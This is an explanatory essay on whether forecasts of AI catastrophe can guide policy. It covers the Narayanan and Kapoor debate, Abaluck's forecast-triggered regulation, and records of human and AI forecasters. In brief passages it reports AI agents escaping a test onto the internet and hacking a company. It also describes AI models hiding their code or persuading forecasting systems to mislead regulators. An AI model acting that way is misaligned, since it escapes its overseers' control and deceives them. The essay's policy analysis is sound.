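Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government, unlike someone offering odds on a horse race, should have to explain the probabilities it acts on, because a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly for anyone to download and adapt. The ban would hurt companies and individuals who benefit from open models, and they could fairly ask the government to justify it. Citing some forecasters' estimate that the risk is 3% wouldn't be much of a justification if the forecasters couldn't explain that figure.

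Small differences between low probabilities matter because the stakes are so high. If a catastrophe would kill a billion people, a 1% risk amounts to ten million expected deaths and a 0.01% risk to 100,000. A government might halt AI development because of the first figure. For people who also count everyone who might ever be born, almost any probability of extinction makes AI the top priority. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief rational because the reward is infinite.

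They deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk. In their view, only people who want to restrict freedom have to justify their estimates. That rule about who must give reasons is not evidence that the risk is low, and someone who thinks a government's first duty is to keep its citizens alive could reject it.

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should choose policies that help across a wide range of possible risks, rather than weigh policies by the probability of extinction. They recommend *resilience*, which means preparing society to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong. Governments could build early-warning systems, require companies to report harmful incidents, protect whistleblowers, and help software developers use AI to defend against cyberattacks. They could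 also pay for research that would reduce the uncertainty, including joint projects between people who disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject *nonproliferation*, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or bans on open models.

### Whether they have revised the view

The 2025 essay repeated the claim that AI risk probabilities lack "meaningful epistemic foundations". In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that acting before anyone has demonstrated harm can be warranted, but said it needs a stronger justification. They said the justification must be stronger still if a measure also burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking.

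They have become less opposed to some measures. In 2025 they listed hardware export controls as an example of nonproliferation, an approach they wanted policymakers to reject. In 2026 they called US controls on chip exports "a modest intervention" about which reasonable people can disagree, though they doubted the controls would delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by more than a few months. They also thought voluntary testing before an AI system's release could give defenders useful time to prepare.

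Kapoor and Narayanan returned to AI safety in September 2026 with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, after hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents got onto the internet during a test and hacked the software company Hugging Face. They present their position as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They have not withdrawn their argument about probabilities, and *At a glance*, an index of their work up to August 2026, still lists it among their "foundational essays".

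### The probability nobody states

Critics reply that anyone who makes AI policy already relies on some probability. A product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, writing in a personal capacity, noted that Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk, and asked by how much. Narayanan and Kapoor also come close to giving a figure. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which implies a limit of about 0.015% for a techno-optimist.

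Many of the policies they recommend don't depend on an unstated probability. A government can protect whistleblowers without deciding whether the chance of extinction is 0.1% or 10%. But the 2025 essay also recommends, cautiously and for now, some policies that could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, such as encouraging open releases. Suppose an open release brings a benefit of 1 if AI stays controllable and a loss of 99 if it doesn't. On average, the release does more good than harm only if the chance of losing control is below 1%, so a government that allows it on this basis is assuming the chance is below 1%.

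Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that nobody knows the 99 either, which is one reason they reject such calculations. The government still has to allow or restrict the release, and "we don't know" supports neither choice. The critics are right about decisions of this kind, where protecting against one danger increases another. But writing down a minister's bad guess doesn't make it more accurate, so their reply gives no reason to trust the published figures.

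The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor treat uncertainty as evidence of safety. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) cites the economist Tyler Cowen's column of 3 March 2020 on two responses to the new coronavirus. Some people expected a pandemic because the virus was spreading so fast in Wuhan. Others thought the worst outcomes unlikely because most of the world, most of the time, doesn't change very quickly. Waiting for proof would have been a serious mistake. The example shows that a speculative danger can be real, but not how often such dangers are, and the group admits that it could have picked a false alarm such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. Forecasters in March 2020 also had case counts and earlier pandemics to work from.

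The group has a stronger reply to a distinction that Narayanan and Kapoor introduced in 2025. They call a risk *speculative* if it might be zero and research could settle the matter. When astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, they hadn't measured its path well enough, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor put a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals in this category. They exclude nuclear war because research can't remove most of the uncertainty about how politics will unfold.

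The AI Futures Project answers that forecasters disagree about nuclear war as well. The middle half of Metaculus users' estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to worry about AI eroding social trust, for which nobody has a precise model. These examples show that the line between the two kinds of risk isn't sharp. Disagreement about AI extinction is still much wider, so Narayanan and Kapoor could argue that its probabilities are worse in degree, but they haven't said how much disagreement makes a probability useless, as that argument would require.

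The AI Futures Project also asks whether Narayanan and Kapoor could keep their rule about justification if they applied it to their own concerns. A law to stop AI from entrenching discrimination may limit companies' freedom on the basis of beliefs that some reasonable people reject. The challenge is fair when applied to such a law, but not to spending money on the same problem. To be consistent, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to examine restrictions meant to prevent discrimination as strictly as those meant to prevent extinction.

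### Visible disagreements and early signs

The Metaculus employee also argues that numbers help people see where they disagree. In the employee's example, one person gives extinction from AI a chance of one in a million and another gives it 10%. An AI-assisted cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person had given such an attack a 1% chance, so they are shocked and move to one in a thousand. The second had given it 80%, so they move only to 10.2%. If both had said only that they were "more concerned", nobody would have learned how differently they see the world.

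The example contains a mistake, which readers can catch only because the example uses numbers, and that helps the employee's case. If you give the attack a 1% chance and would raise your estimate to one in a thousand if it happened, that possibility alone contributes one in 100,000 to your estimate today, ten times your starting figure of one in a million. To be consistent, you could raise it to one in 10,000 at most.

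Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of this, since they don't want forecasters to stop publishing and they praise the XPT for explaining its methods. But they doubt that numbers communicate as clearly as supporters hope, because Khan thought 15% was optimistic and experts were bewildered. More importantly, a government that knows one group says 0.38% and another says 3% still doesn't know which group to believe.

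The employee also suggests paying less attention to the final probability and more to events that might precede a catastrophe. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The combined forecast was 34% within days, 45% by 28 January and 70% by 11 February. Over the same weeks, *Foreign Policy* published an article saying Russia probably wouldn't invade, and Al Jazeera published one saying it wouldn't. Russia invaded on 24 February. A government could watch forecasts of AI-assisted cyberattacks, or of China seizing Taiwan's chip factories, in the same way.

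The two sides agree most about forecasts of AI milestones. Narayanan and Kapoor think these forecasts are useful because forecasters can build a track record, but they warn that a question precise enough to score may no longer measure what matters. In 2024, Metaculus users gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

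The employee goes further and treats Metaculus's record on AI progress as a sign that its users understand what is going on, but that doesn't make them reliable forecasters of extinction. The XPT's experts and superforecasters disagreed mostly about what would happen after AGI arrived, and a good record on earlier milestones can't show which group is right.

### Forecasts without a decision

Even an accurate forecast is of little use if nobody would act differently because of it. Sempere (2023), a working forecaster, makes this complaint in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*. He compares AI forecasts with those someone might use to decide whether to found a company, such as how often new companies succeed and how the likely income compares with a salary. But the first questions in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress were how many papers on language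 processing would appear online by 2030, and how much software would contribute to the US economy. Sempere couldn't see what decision the answers would affect.

He suggests asking whether a line of safety research will succeed, or whether a funder will renew its grants to a safety organisation. Such questions might be harder to word and score. He also finds that forecasters often do more good by studying a subject in depth and writing a report with some predictions than by producing predictions alone.

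A forecast that does affect a decision is hard to judge afterwards. If forecasters announce a high risk and the government prevents the disaster, the forecasters will look wrong. They could instead give the probability of disaster if nobody acts, but once somebody acts, no one can score that forecast. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay adds that for AI it is hard to say what "nobody acts" means. Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit if everyone leaves it alone. But AI companies work on making their systems controllable as a normal part of building a product, so there is no obvious line between ordinary development and prevention.

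Sempere thinks forecasting does reasonably well compared with the alternatives, and he doesn't conclude that governments should give it up. He thinks scenario planning could be worse, because planners may assume even more about the future.

### Regulation that depends on a forecast

Jason Abaluck, an economist, starts from the decision. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), he proposes that regulators stop AI development when the forecast risk gets too high. Many existing proposals wait until an AI system has demonstrated a dangerous ability, and he fears that this would be too late. His system would work as follows:

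1. A government agency, or an organisation it hires, builds several forecasting systems from different AI models. They can read, but not change, the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company.
2. Each system separately estimates the probability of particular disasters within one, three, six and twelve months if the company continues with its plans.
3. A formula fixed in advance turns these estimates into one headline figure, for example by taking the highest risk.
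4. If the figure crosses a threshold, the company must pause further development of its most advanced AI while people carry out an extensive audit.
5. The company can resume when the forecast risk of resuming has fallen and stayed down for a fixed period.

Each forecast would be defined as precisely as a bet on a prediction market. In one of Abaluck's examples, the systems would assume that OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without stronger protections against biological misuse. They would then estimate the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029 and that access to GPT-7 is a substantial cause.

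Abaluck wouldn't give AI systems this role yet. In his analysis of a public forecasting test, the best ones are now about as accurate as the median member of the public but worse than superforecasters. He wants them to first show that they can accurately forecast more frequent events, such as the release dates of new models, test results and minor security failures. Until they match superforecasters, regulators would also use superforecasters' estimates.

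The proposal answers Sempere's complaint, since everyone would know beforehand what a given number would lead to. It also gives forecasters much better information than the XPT's participants had. It doesn't fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor. A system could predict release dates very well and still be very bad at predicting a million deaths, for which it has no comparable cases. And whenever a high forecast stops a release, nobody finds out whether the release would have caused a disaster, so the forecasts that cost companies the most would be the hardest to check.

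Abaluck says a 10% risk of extinction within a year would demand immediate action and that even a modest risk could justify a shutdown, but he calls for a separate analysis to set the threshold. He also acknowledges that his forecasts would show only that something needs to be done. To choose between a pause and stricter security, for instance, a regulator would need to know how far each would lower the risk.

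Companies might hide information from the forecasting systems, and AI models might hide their own code or persuade the systems to mislead the regulator. Abaluck proposes audits, criminal penalties for deliberate concealment, and a varied set of forecasting models whose identities the companies don't know. He doesn't expect these measures to prevent all evasion.

The proposal fits least well with the demand for public reasons. To protect trade secrets, the forecasting systems would publish only their probabilities and give regulators sealed explanations. A company that had to stop work would learn only that the probability had exceeded the limit, and the public would have to trust that the sealed explanation was good. Publishing the explanations would help, but they would draw on the private code and research notes that Abaluck's system has to keep secret.

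## How forecasts about AI have turned out so far

Abaluck wants AI systems to show that they can forecast frequent, minor events before regulators trust their forecasts of disasters. Human forecasters now have a partial record of that kind, which so far consists of forecasts about AI's abilities and commercial success and short-range forecasts on other subjects. No forecast of AI catastrophe has yet resolved in a way that tests it. The XPT's first deadline for such a forecast is 2030, and if no catastrophe happens by then, superforecasters and experts will score almost the same.

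### The XPT's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's September 2025 report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, summarises how participants did on them. Four of the questions concerned AI's performance on difficult tests. Three were about MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions; MMLU, which tests knowledge of 57 academic subjects; and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages. The fourth asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

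| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Four results that forecasters considered unlikely are stronger evidence against their forecasts than one would be, but how much stronger depends on how closely the results are linked. If the four were independent, the chance of all of them happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But a better AI system tends to do better on all four tests. If winning olympiad gold guaranteed the other three results, the chance of all four would equal the chance of gold, which the superforecasters put at 2.3%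 and the experts at 8.6%. On either assumption, the experts' figures fit what happened better.

Both groups instead overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

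On both subjects, the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The climate results suggest that the experts may have done better on AI because specialists are more hopeful about new technology in general, rather than because they understand their own field better. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. The overall result also depends on the mix of questions, since more questions about AI tests would have favoured the experts and more about climate technology would have favoured the superforecasters.

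### Competing with a straight line

The institute also compared the participants' forecasts with those of two simple rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that the recent trend will continue. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either rule. The median forecast did better, but the institute found only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule.

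The participants scored much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical member would have ranked at about the third percentile of participants. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change works well on such questions, but it would have been useless for predicting MATH scores and could never predict a catastrophe.

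Forecasters struggle to beat simple rules in other fields too. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat basic statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film takings. The post argues that a small margin can still reflect real skill when a subject is hard to predict. In the sports data, forecasts that used the teams' past results were 0.8 percentage points better than those based only on which team was at home, and the market's were another 0.4 points better.

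When people have measured a quantity for years, one researcher who extrapolates the trend may forecast it as well as a whole tournament, but there is no such trend to extrapolate for AI catastrophe.

### Other surveys and panels

Groups have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* grades the 2016 AI Impacts survey, which asked AI researchers when they expected AI to reach each of 32 milestones. The article finds the forecasts "just right" overall, though it notes that deciding when AI first reached a milestone is hard and subjective.

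The errors were larger in a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised in 2021. The best AI system could then solve about 7% of the MATH problems. Steinhardt's forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and about 50% by June 2025. At the end of June 2022, Google announced a system that scored 50%, three years earlier than forecast. The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, but slightly overestimated progress in making image recognition resistant to deliberate tampering. The XPT was already under way when Google made its announcement, yet its participants still underestimated progress on MATH.

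People who expect AI to change the world soon have done better on such tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey that 421 people took around the start of 2025. The organisers recruited them mainly through social media and an AI newsletter. Most had some experience in the field, and half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

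| Measure | Around the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (a human expert scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
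| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, possibly because of faults in the test. An audit that OpenAI released in February 2026 found that at least 82 of the test's 500 problems reject correct solutions, so the forecast score of 88% may have been impossible to achieve. The forecast for Cybench was too low, partly because some forecasters expected AI companies to avoid publicising high scores on a hacking test. They were forecasting what companies would report as well as what AI could do.

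The largest error was about revenue. The survey gave people an outdated starting figure, but that explains only part of the error. According to Epoch AI, the three companies' actual revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling would have given only $19.2 billion. These forecasters were among the people most optimistic about AI's abilities, yet they expected barely half the revenue that the companies reached. They also expected about three times as much public concern as there was.

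People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better or worse on the survey than people who expected them later. Two forecasters can agree about next year's test scores and disagree about whether those scores mean machines will soon replace workers.

Forecasters in the same survey estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance of a rise from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and OpenAI did raise the rating. Many forecasters had correctly doubted that AI could invent new kinds of threat, but they had not expected it to give much help to people with only basic training.

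Epoch AI compares this error with a 2025 study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated AI's usefulness to such people. The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants when AI would match a team of leading virologists at solving practical laboratory problems. Most expected this to happen after 2030, but when researchers ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3, which was already on sale, had reached that level.

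That mistake directly affects a risk estimate. The median expert in the study put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills over 100,000 people at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI had this ability. AI already had it by the time the institute published the results, so anyone who quoted the 0.3% was using a forecast that assumed AI was less capable than it was. The conditional forecast was still usable. This is a practical argument for asking for conditional forecasts, as LEAP does, since a panel can then misjudge the speed of AI progress and still have some usable estimates of risk.

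LEAP's own forecasts of progress have started badly. In late 2025, it asked how well AI would do on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

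A reader commented that the test had only 15 hard problems at the time. The four best earlier systems had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Each extra problem raised the score by almost seven percentage points, so a little luck could turn a good forecast into a bad one. The reader also noted that the earlier systems had solved three different problems between them, which makes the improvement look smaller. The experts still expected slower progress than occurred, but five years is a misleading measure of their error.

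LEAP's panelists made a similar forecast in spring 2026 about a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of the longest software tasks an AI system can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best figure was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5, and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted. Superforecasters had expected slower progress than experts in the XPT, but in this survey they expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts said 2030.

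### Researchers' own forecasts

The clearest example of an error in the other direction is *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's month-by-month scenario of AI automating its own development. The group published it in April 2025 and later judged that progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as predicted. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the figure to 70–90%. At that pace, an event the scenario placed two years ahead would take 27 to 34 months. This is a small error for a forecast that many readers dismissed as science fiction. But the scenario's most important claims, that AI research will speed up enormously and that humans may lose control, concern events that had not happened when the group graded it.

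In the same update, the group changed its forecasting model to allow for the training that AI systems need before they benefit from better software. This lowered the forecast probability of very fast progress. The group also said its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as technology allows, so if companies slow down on purpose, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecasts were right.

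Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model of AI timelines, which she built at Open Philanthropy, probably put the arrival of transformative AI too late. Using the human brain and biological evolution as guides, she estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the world economy, and when someone could afford that much. Her central estimate was around 2050, which she moved to about 2040 two years later. Neither date has arrived, so the forecast can't yet be checked against events, and the revision only shows that Cotra came to think her original estimate was too late.

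Cotra has also made forecasts that resolve much sooner. She came third of the 421 people in the 2025 survey. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she scores ten predictions from that January. For each of five kinds of task, she had given AI an 80% chance of managing an easier task by the end of the year and a 20% chance of managing a harder one. By mid-August, AI systems had finished a Pokémon game and achieved perfect scores at the 2026 mathematical olympiad, both among the easier tasks, but none had organised a wedding for 100 guests, one of the harder ones. She concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead.

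Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, also made forecasts about the olympiad as part of a dispute over how suddenly AI would improve. In early 2022, Christiano, who expected gradual progress, gave an 8% probability that an AI would be good enough for a gold medal by 2025. Yudkowsky, who thought large jumps more likely, gave at least 16%. AI reached that level in time, so Yudkowsky's forecast was better, though he too had thought it unlikely. A reader who had found the two men's views equally plausible should now favour Yudkowsky's by about two to one, which is a modest change.

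Leaders of AI companies have mostly predicted things too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an online scorecard, had settled five prominent predictions by August 2026, and only the one about olympiad gold had come true. The four misses were predictions by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code, by Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and an older one by Geoffrey Hinton that AI would make radiologists obsolete.

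Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judges the companies more favourably. Todd compares forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, that AI experts also underestimated it, and that company leaders overestimated it only a little. He estimates that things they promised in six months took between six and 18. Both assessments can be right, because the scorecard counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss, the same as one that never comes true. However, 18 months is three times as long as promised, so "a little" understates the error at that end of the range.

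### Why nobody can rank the two kinds of record yet

The table shows how the main forecasts compare and who graded them.

| Forecast | Direction of error | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|
| XPT, AI tests | Too slow | The organisers |
| Steinhardt's contest | Mostly too slow | The organiser |
| 2025 survey, AI tests | Close, on the whole | The organisers and Epoch AI |
| 2025 survey, revenue | Much too slow | The organisers and Epoch AI |
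| LEAP, programming and software tasks | Too slow so far | The organisers |
| *AI 2027* | Too fast | The authors |
| Cotra's predictions for 2026 | Too slow | Cotra, with help from two AI systems |
| Christiano and Yudkowsky, olympiad gold | Too slow | The public result |
| Company leaders | Too fast | Todd and AI Forecast Ledger |

These forecasters answered different questions at different times, so their results don't show that groups expect too little of AI or that individuals get closer. The XPT's participants were forecasting up to three years ahead, before ChatGPT came out. *AI 2027* was written with knowledge of ChatGPT and its successors, and its graded forecasts covered only the next nine months, which made the task easier.

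Two individuals and two groups in the XPT answered nearly the same question about olympiad gold in the same year. The superforecasters said 2.3%, Christiano 8%, the XPT's experts 8.6% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Yudkowsky did better than both groups, and Christiano did slightly worse than the experts. A fair comparison would need dozens of questions like this.

People who grade their own forecasts also have a lot of freedom in how they score them. Cotra's probabilities implied that AI would manage about five of her ten tasks by the end of 2026, four of the easier ones and one of the harder. By mid-August, it had managed two on a strict reading, which makes her forecasts look about right, and all five on a lenient reading, which makes them look too slow. The lenient count includes organising a children's party, because one of her AI assistants thought an AI had probably done so somewhere without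 anyone reporting it. It also includes writing a paper good enough for a top mathematics or computer science journal. Cotra thought AI had clearly done this until other people objected that it couldn't explain its proofs well enough. She described all these doubts openly.

Tournament organisers also grade their own work, but they write the criteria in advance, which leaves them less room to interpret the results. The criteria aren't perfect, as the faulty software problems show.

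The third difficulty is that people mostly hear about individuals whose predictions came true. Suppose 1,000 people online each answer five yes-or-no questions about AI by tossing a coin. About 31 of them will get all five right and have every reason to tell people. A list of the most publicised predictions has the opposite bias, because confident claims about dramatic events attract attention and usually turn out wrong. The organisers of the XPT and LEAP know who took part before anyone's forecast resolves, so they can't leave out the people who did badly. That makes a tournament's record more trustworthy than an individual's, even where its forecasts are worse. Researchers could remove most of the problem by answering the same questions as the panels, on the same dates.

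### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts too, and the Forecasting Research Institute runs an ongoing test, ForecastBench, of how well they predict future events. Half the questions come from data such as share prices and economic statistics, and half from prediction markets and similar websites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which often require judgement about events without close precedents.

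People had expected this to take longer. In a LEAP survey reported in February 2026, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench in 2028, the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2033. A linear extrapolation was again more accurate. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a research review, cites the institute's extrapolation from October 2025, which projected that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026.

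In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment objects that many of the superforecasters who gave early dates thought the milestone would mean little. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but its criticisms are specific. AI systems have an advantage on questions that mostly require looking up data, and if companies enter enough systems, one will eventually win by chance. Early results also may not last. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters in a provisional ranking in March 2026, but by April only one still was.

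Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* mainly objects that the human score comes from a single exercise in 2024. The AI systems have answered different questions since then, and the institute uses statistics to adjust for how hard each set was. The institute admits that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned to question superforecasters again in autumn 2026.

Another weakness of the market questions is that forecasters see the current market price before they answer, so they can do well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026, nearly all of them AI systems. None reliably beat the price, and 442 did worse. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Parity between those two may show only that both stay close to the market price.

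Metaculus avoids relying on an old human score by having people and AI systems answer the same new questions. In its tournaments, a team of ten professional forecasters competes against a team of the ten best AI systems, or *bots*. A score of zero in the table means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
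| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that the professionals' lead over the bots in the last season was far too small to rule out luck. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to a team doesn't help. A team that combined all 274 bots scored about 12 points below the professionals, because the weaker bots added mistakes without adding information.

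The teams had become closely matched by the spring tournament. The professionals did better on 64% of the 99 questions that both answered, but the bots often won by larger margins when they won, according to Metaculus. The bots were ahead on numeric questions and behind on yes-or-no questions, the kind used to forecast an AI catastrophe, although there were too few of either type to be sure.

Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems took first, second and fifth place against hundreds of entrants in another contest, the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026. One of them, from the London company Mantic, beat every human, according to CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026). A single season involves a good deal of luck, but the trend has persuaded at least one former sceptic. De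 Neufville, who works with Preseen, a company that makes forecasting systems, had written that AI could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he wrote that he now thinks it is close.

Cheap AI forecasters of this quality would let an organiser ask thousands of detailed questions about AI risk without recruiting anyone or waiting four months. But they, like human forecasters, seem to predict AI progress poorly. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics, that year. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* counts this among their failures and says such forecasters have underestimated AI every year.

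It gives two explanations. The first is bad luck. Even well-calibrated forecasters sometimes miss, and because AI's abilities improve together, several years of misses may amount to one unlucky event. If so, forecasters don't need to change their methods. The second is that the usual forecasting method fails for AI. Good forecasters normally start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little for present circumstances. With AI, people who reasoned from a broad theory, such as the idea that more computation keeps producing better systems, may have done better.

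Metaculus's standard prompt for its own forecasting bots includes the usual advice that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is sensible for elections and wars, but it would have misled the bots about progress on the MATH benchmark. The opposite instruction doesn't solve the problem. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that when someone asks an AI system to adopt the views of people who expect very fast progress, it raises all its AI-related figures without working out what those views imply.

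## Whether short-range accuracy says anything about catastrophe

No forecaster, human or AI, has a track record of forecasting catastrophes. People who trust superforecasters' estimates of AI risk therefore infer that someone who forecasts well over months deserves more trust than other people about events decades away. Without that inference, the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction by 2100 deserves no special attention, because they are thoughtful people but most of them know little about AI.

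Accuracy on short-range questions is a reason to trust a forecaster's estimate of AI catastrophe only if forecasting skill carries over from short horizons to long ones, from geopolitics to technology, and from common events to rare ones.

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019), a review for Open Philanthropy, reports that most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, where superforecasters got their name, were for events one to six months away. The XPT's participants had to look 78 years ahead, at least 150 times as far, to estimate the probability of extinction by 2100. Over a few months, a forecaster can do well by following the news closely and assuming that most things will stay as they are, but neither habit helps much in forecasting the world of 2090.

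Elections and border disputes also have many precedents, while a new technology may do something that nothing has done before. The superforecasters' errors about AI tests suggest that their skill carries over to technology imperfectly at best.

On ordinary questions, forecasters score well by distinguishing events with a 20% chance from events with a 60% chance. They get almost no practice with very small probabilities. If the risk of extinction from AI were the same every year, a 0.38% risk by 2100 would mean a yearly risk of about 1 in 20,000, and a 3% risk would mean about 1 in 2,600. A forecaster could have an excellent record on one-year questions while treating both yearly risks as zero.

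### The test in the XPT

The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the XPT, tested whether people who forecast well in the short run had different views about long-term risk. Once 38 questions had resolved, it divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' median risk estimates for 2100. It also calculated the correlation between accuracy and the estimates for various threats. All the correlations were close to zero, meaning that knowing someone's accuracy barely helped to predict their estimates, and none was statistically significant.

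The tournament gives little support for using forecasting records to settle the dispute between superforecasters and experts. Its organisers found no link between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of the probability of AI extinction. If the most accurate quarter had typically put it at 0.1% and the least accurate quarter at 5%, readers would have had some reason to prefer the lower figure. Superforecasters and experts were also about equally accurate overall, so neither group's short-range results make its long-range views more credible than the other's.

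But the result doesn't show that the forecasts are worthless, because the test compares participants with each other and can't show whether they are right on average. If all of them had given exactly the right probability of extinction, those who were accurate on short-range questions would still have given the same answer as those who weren't.

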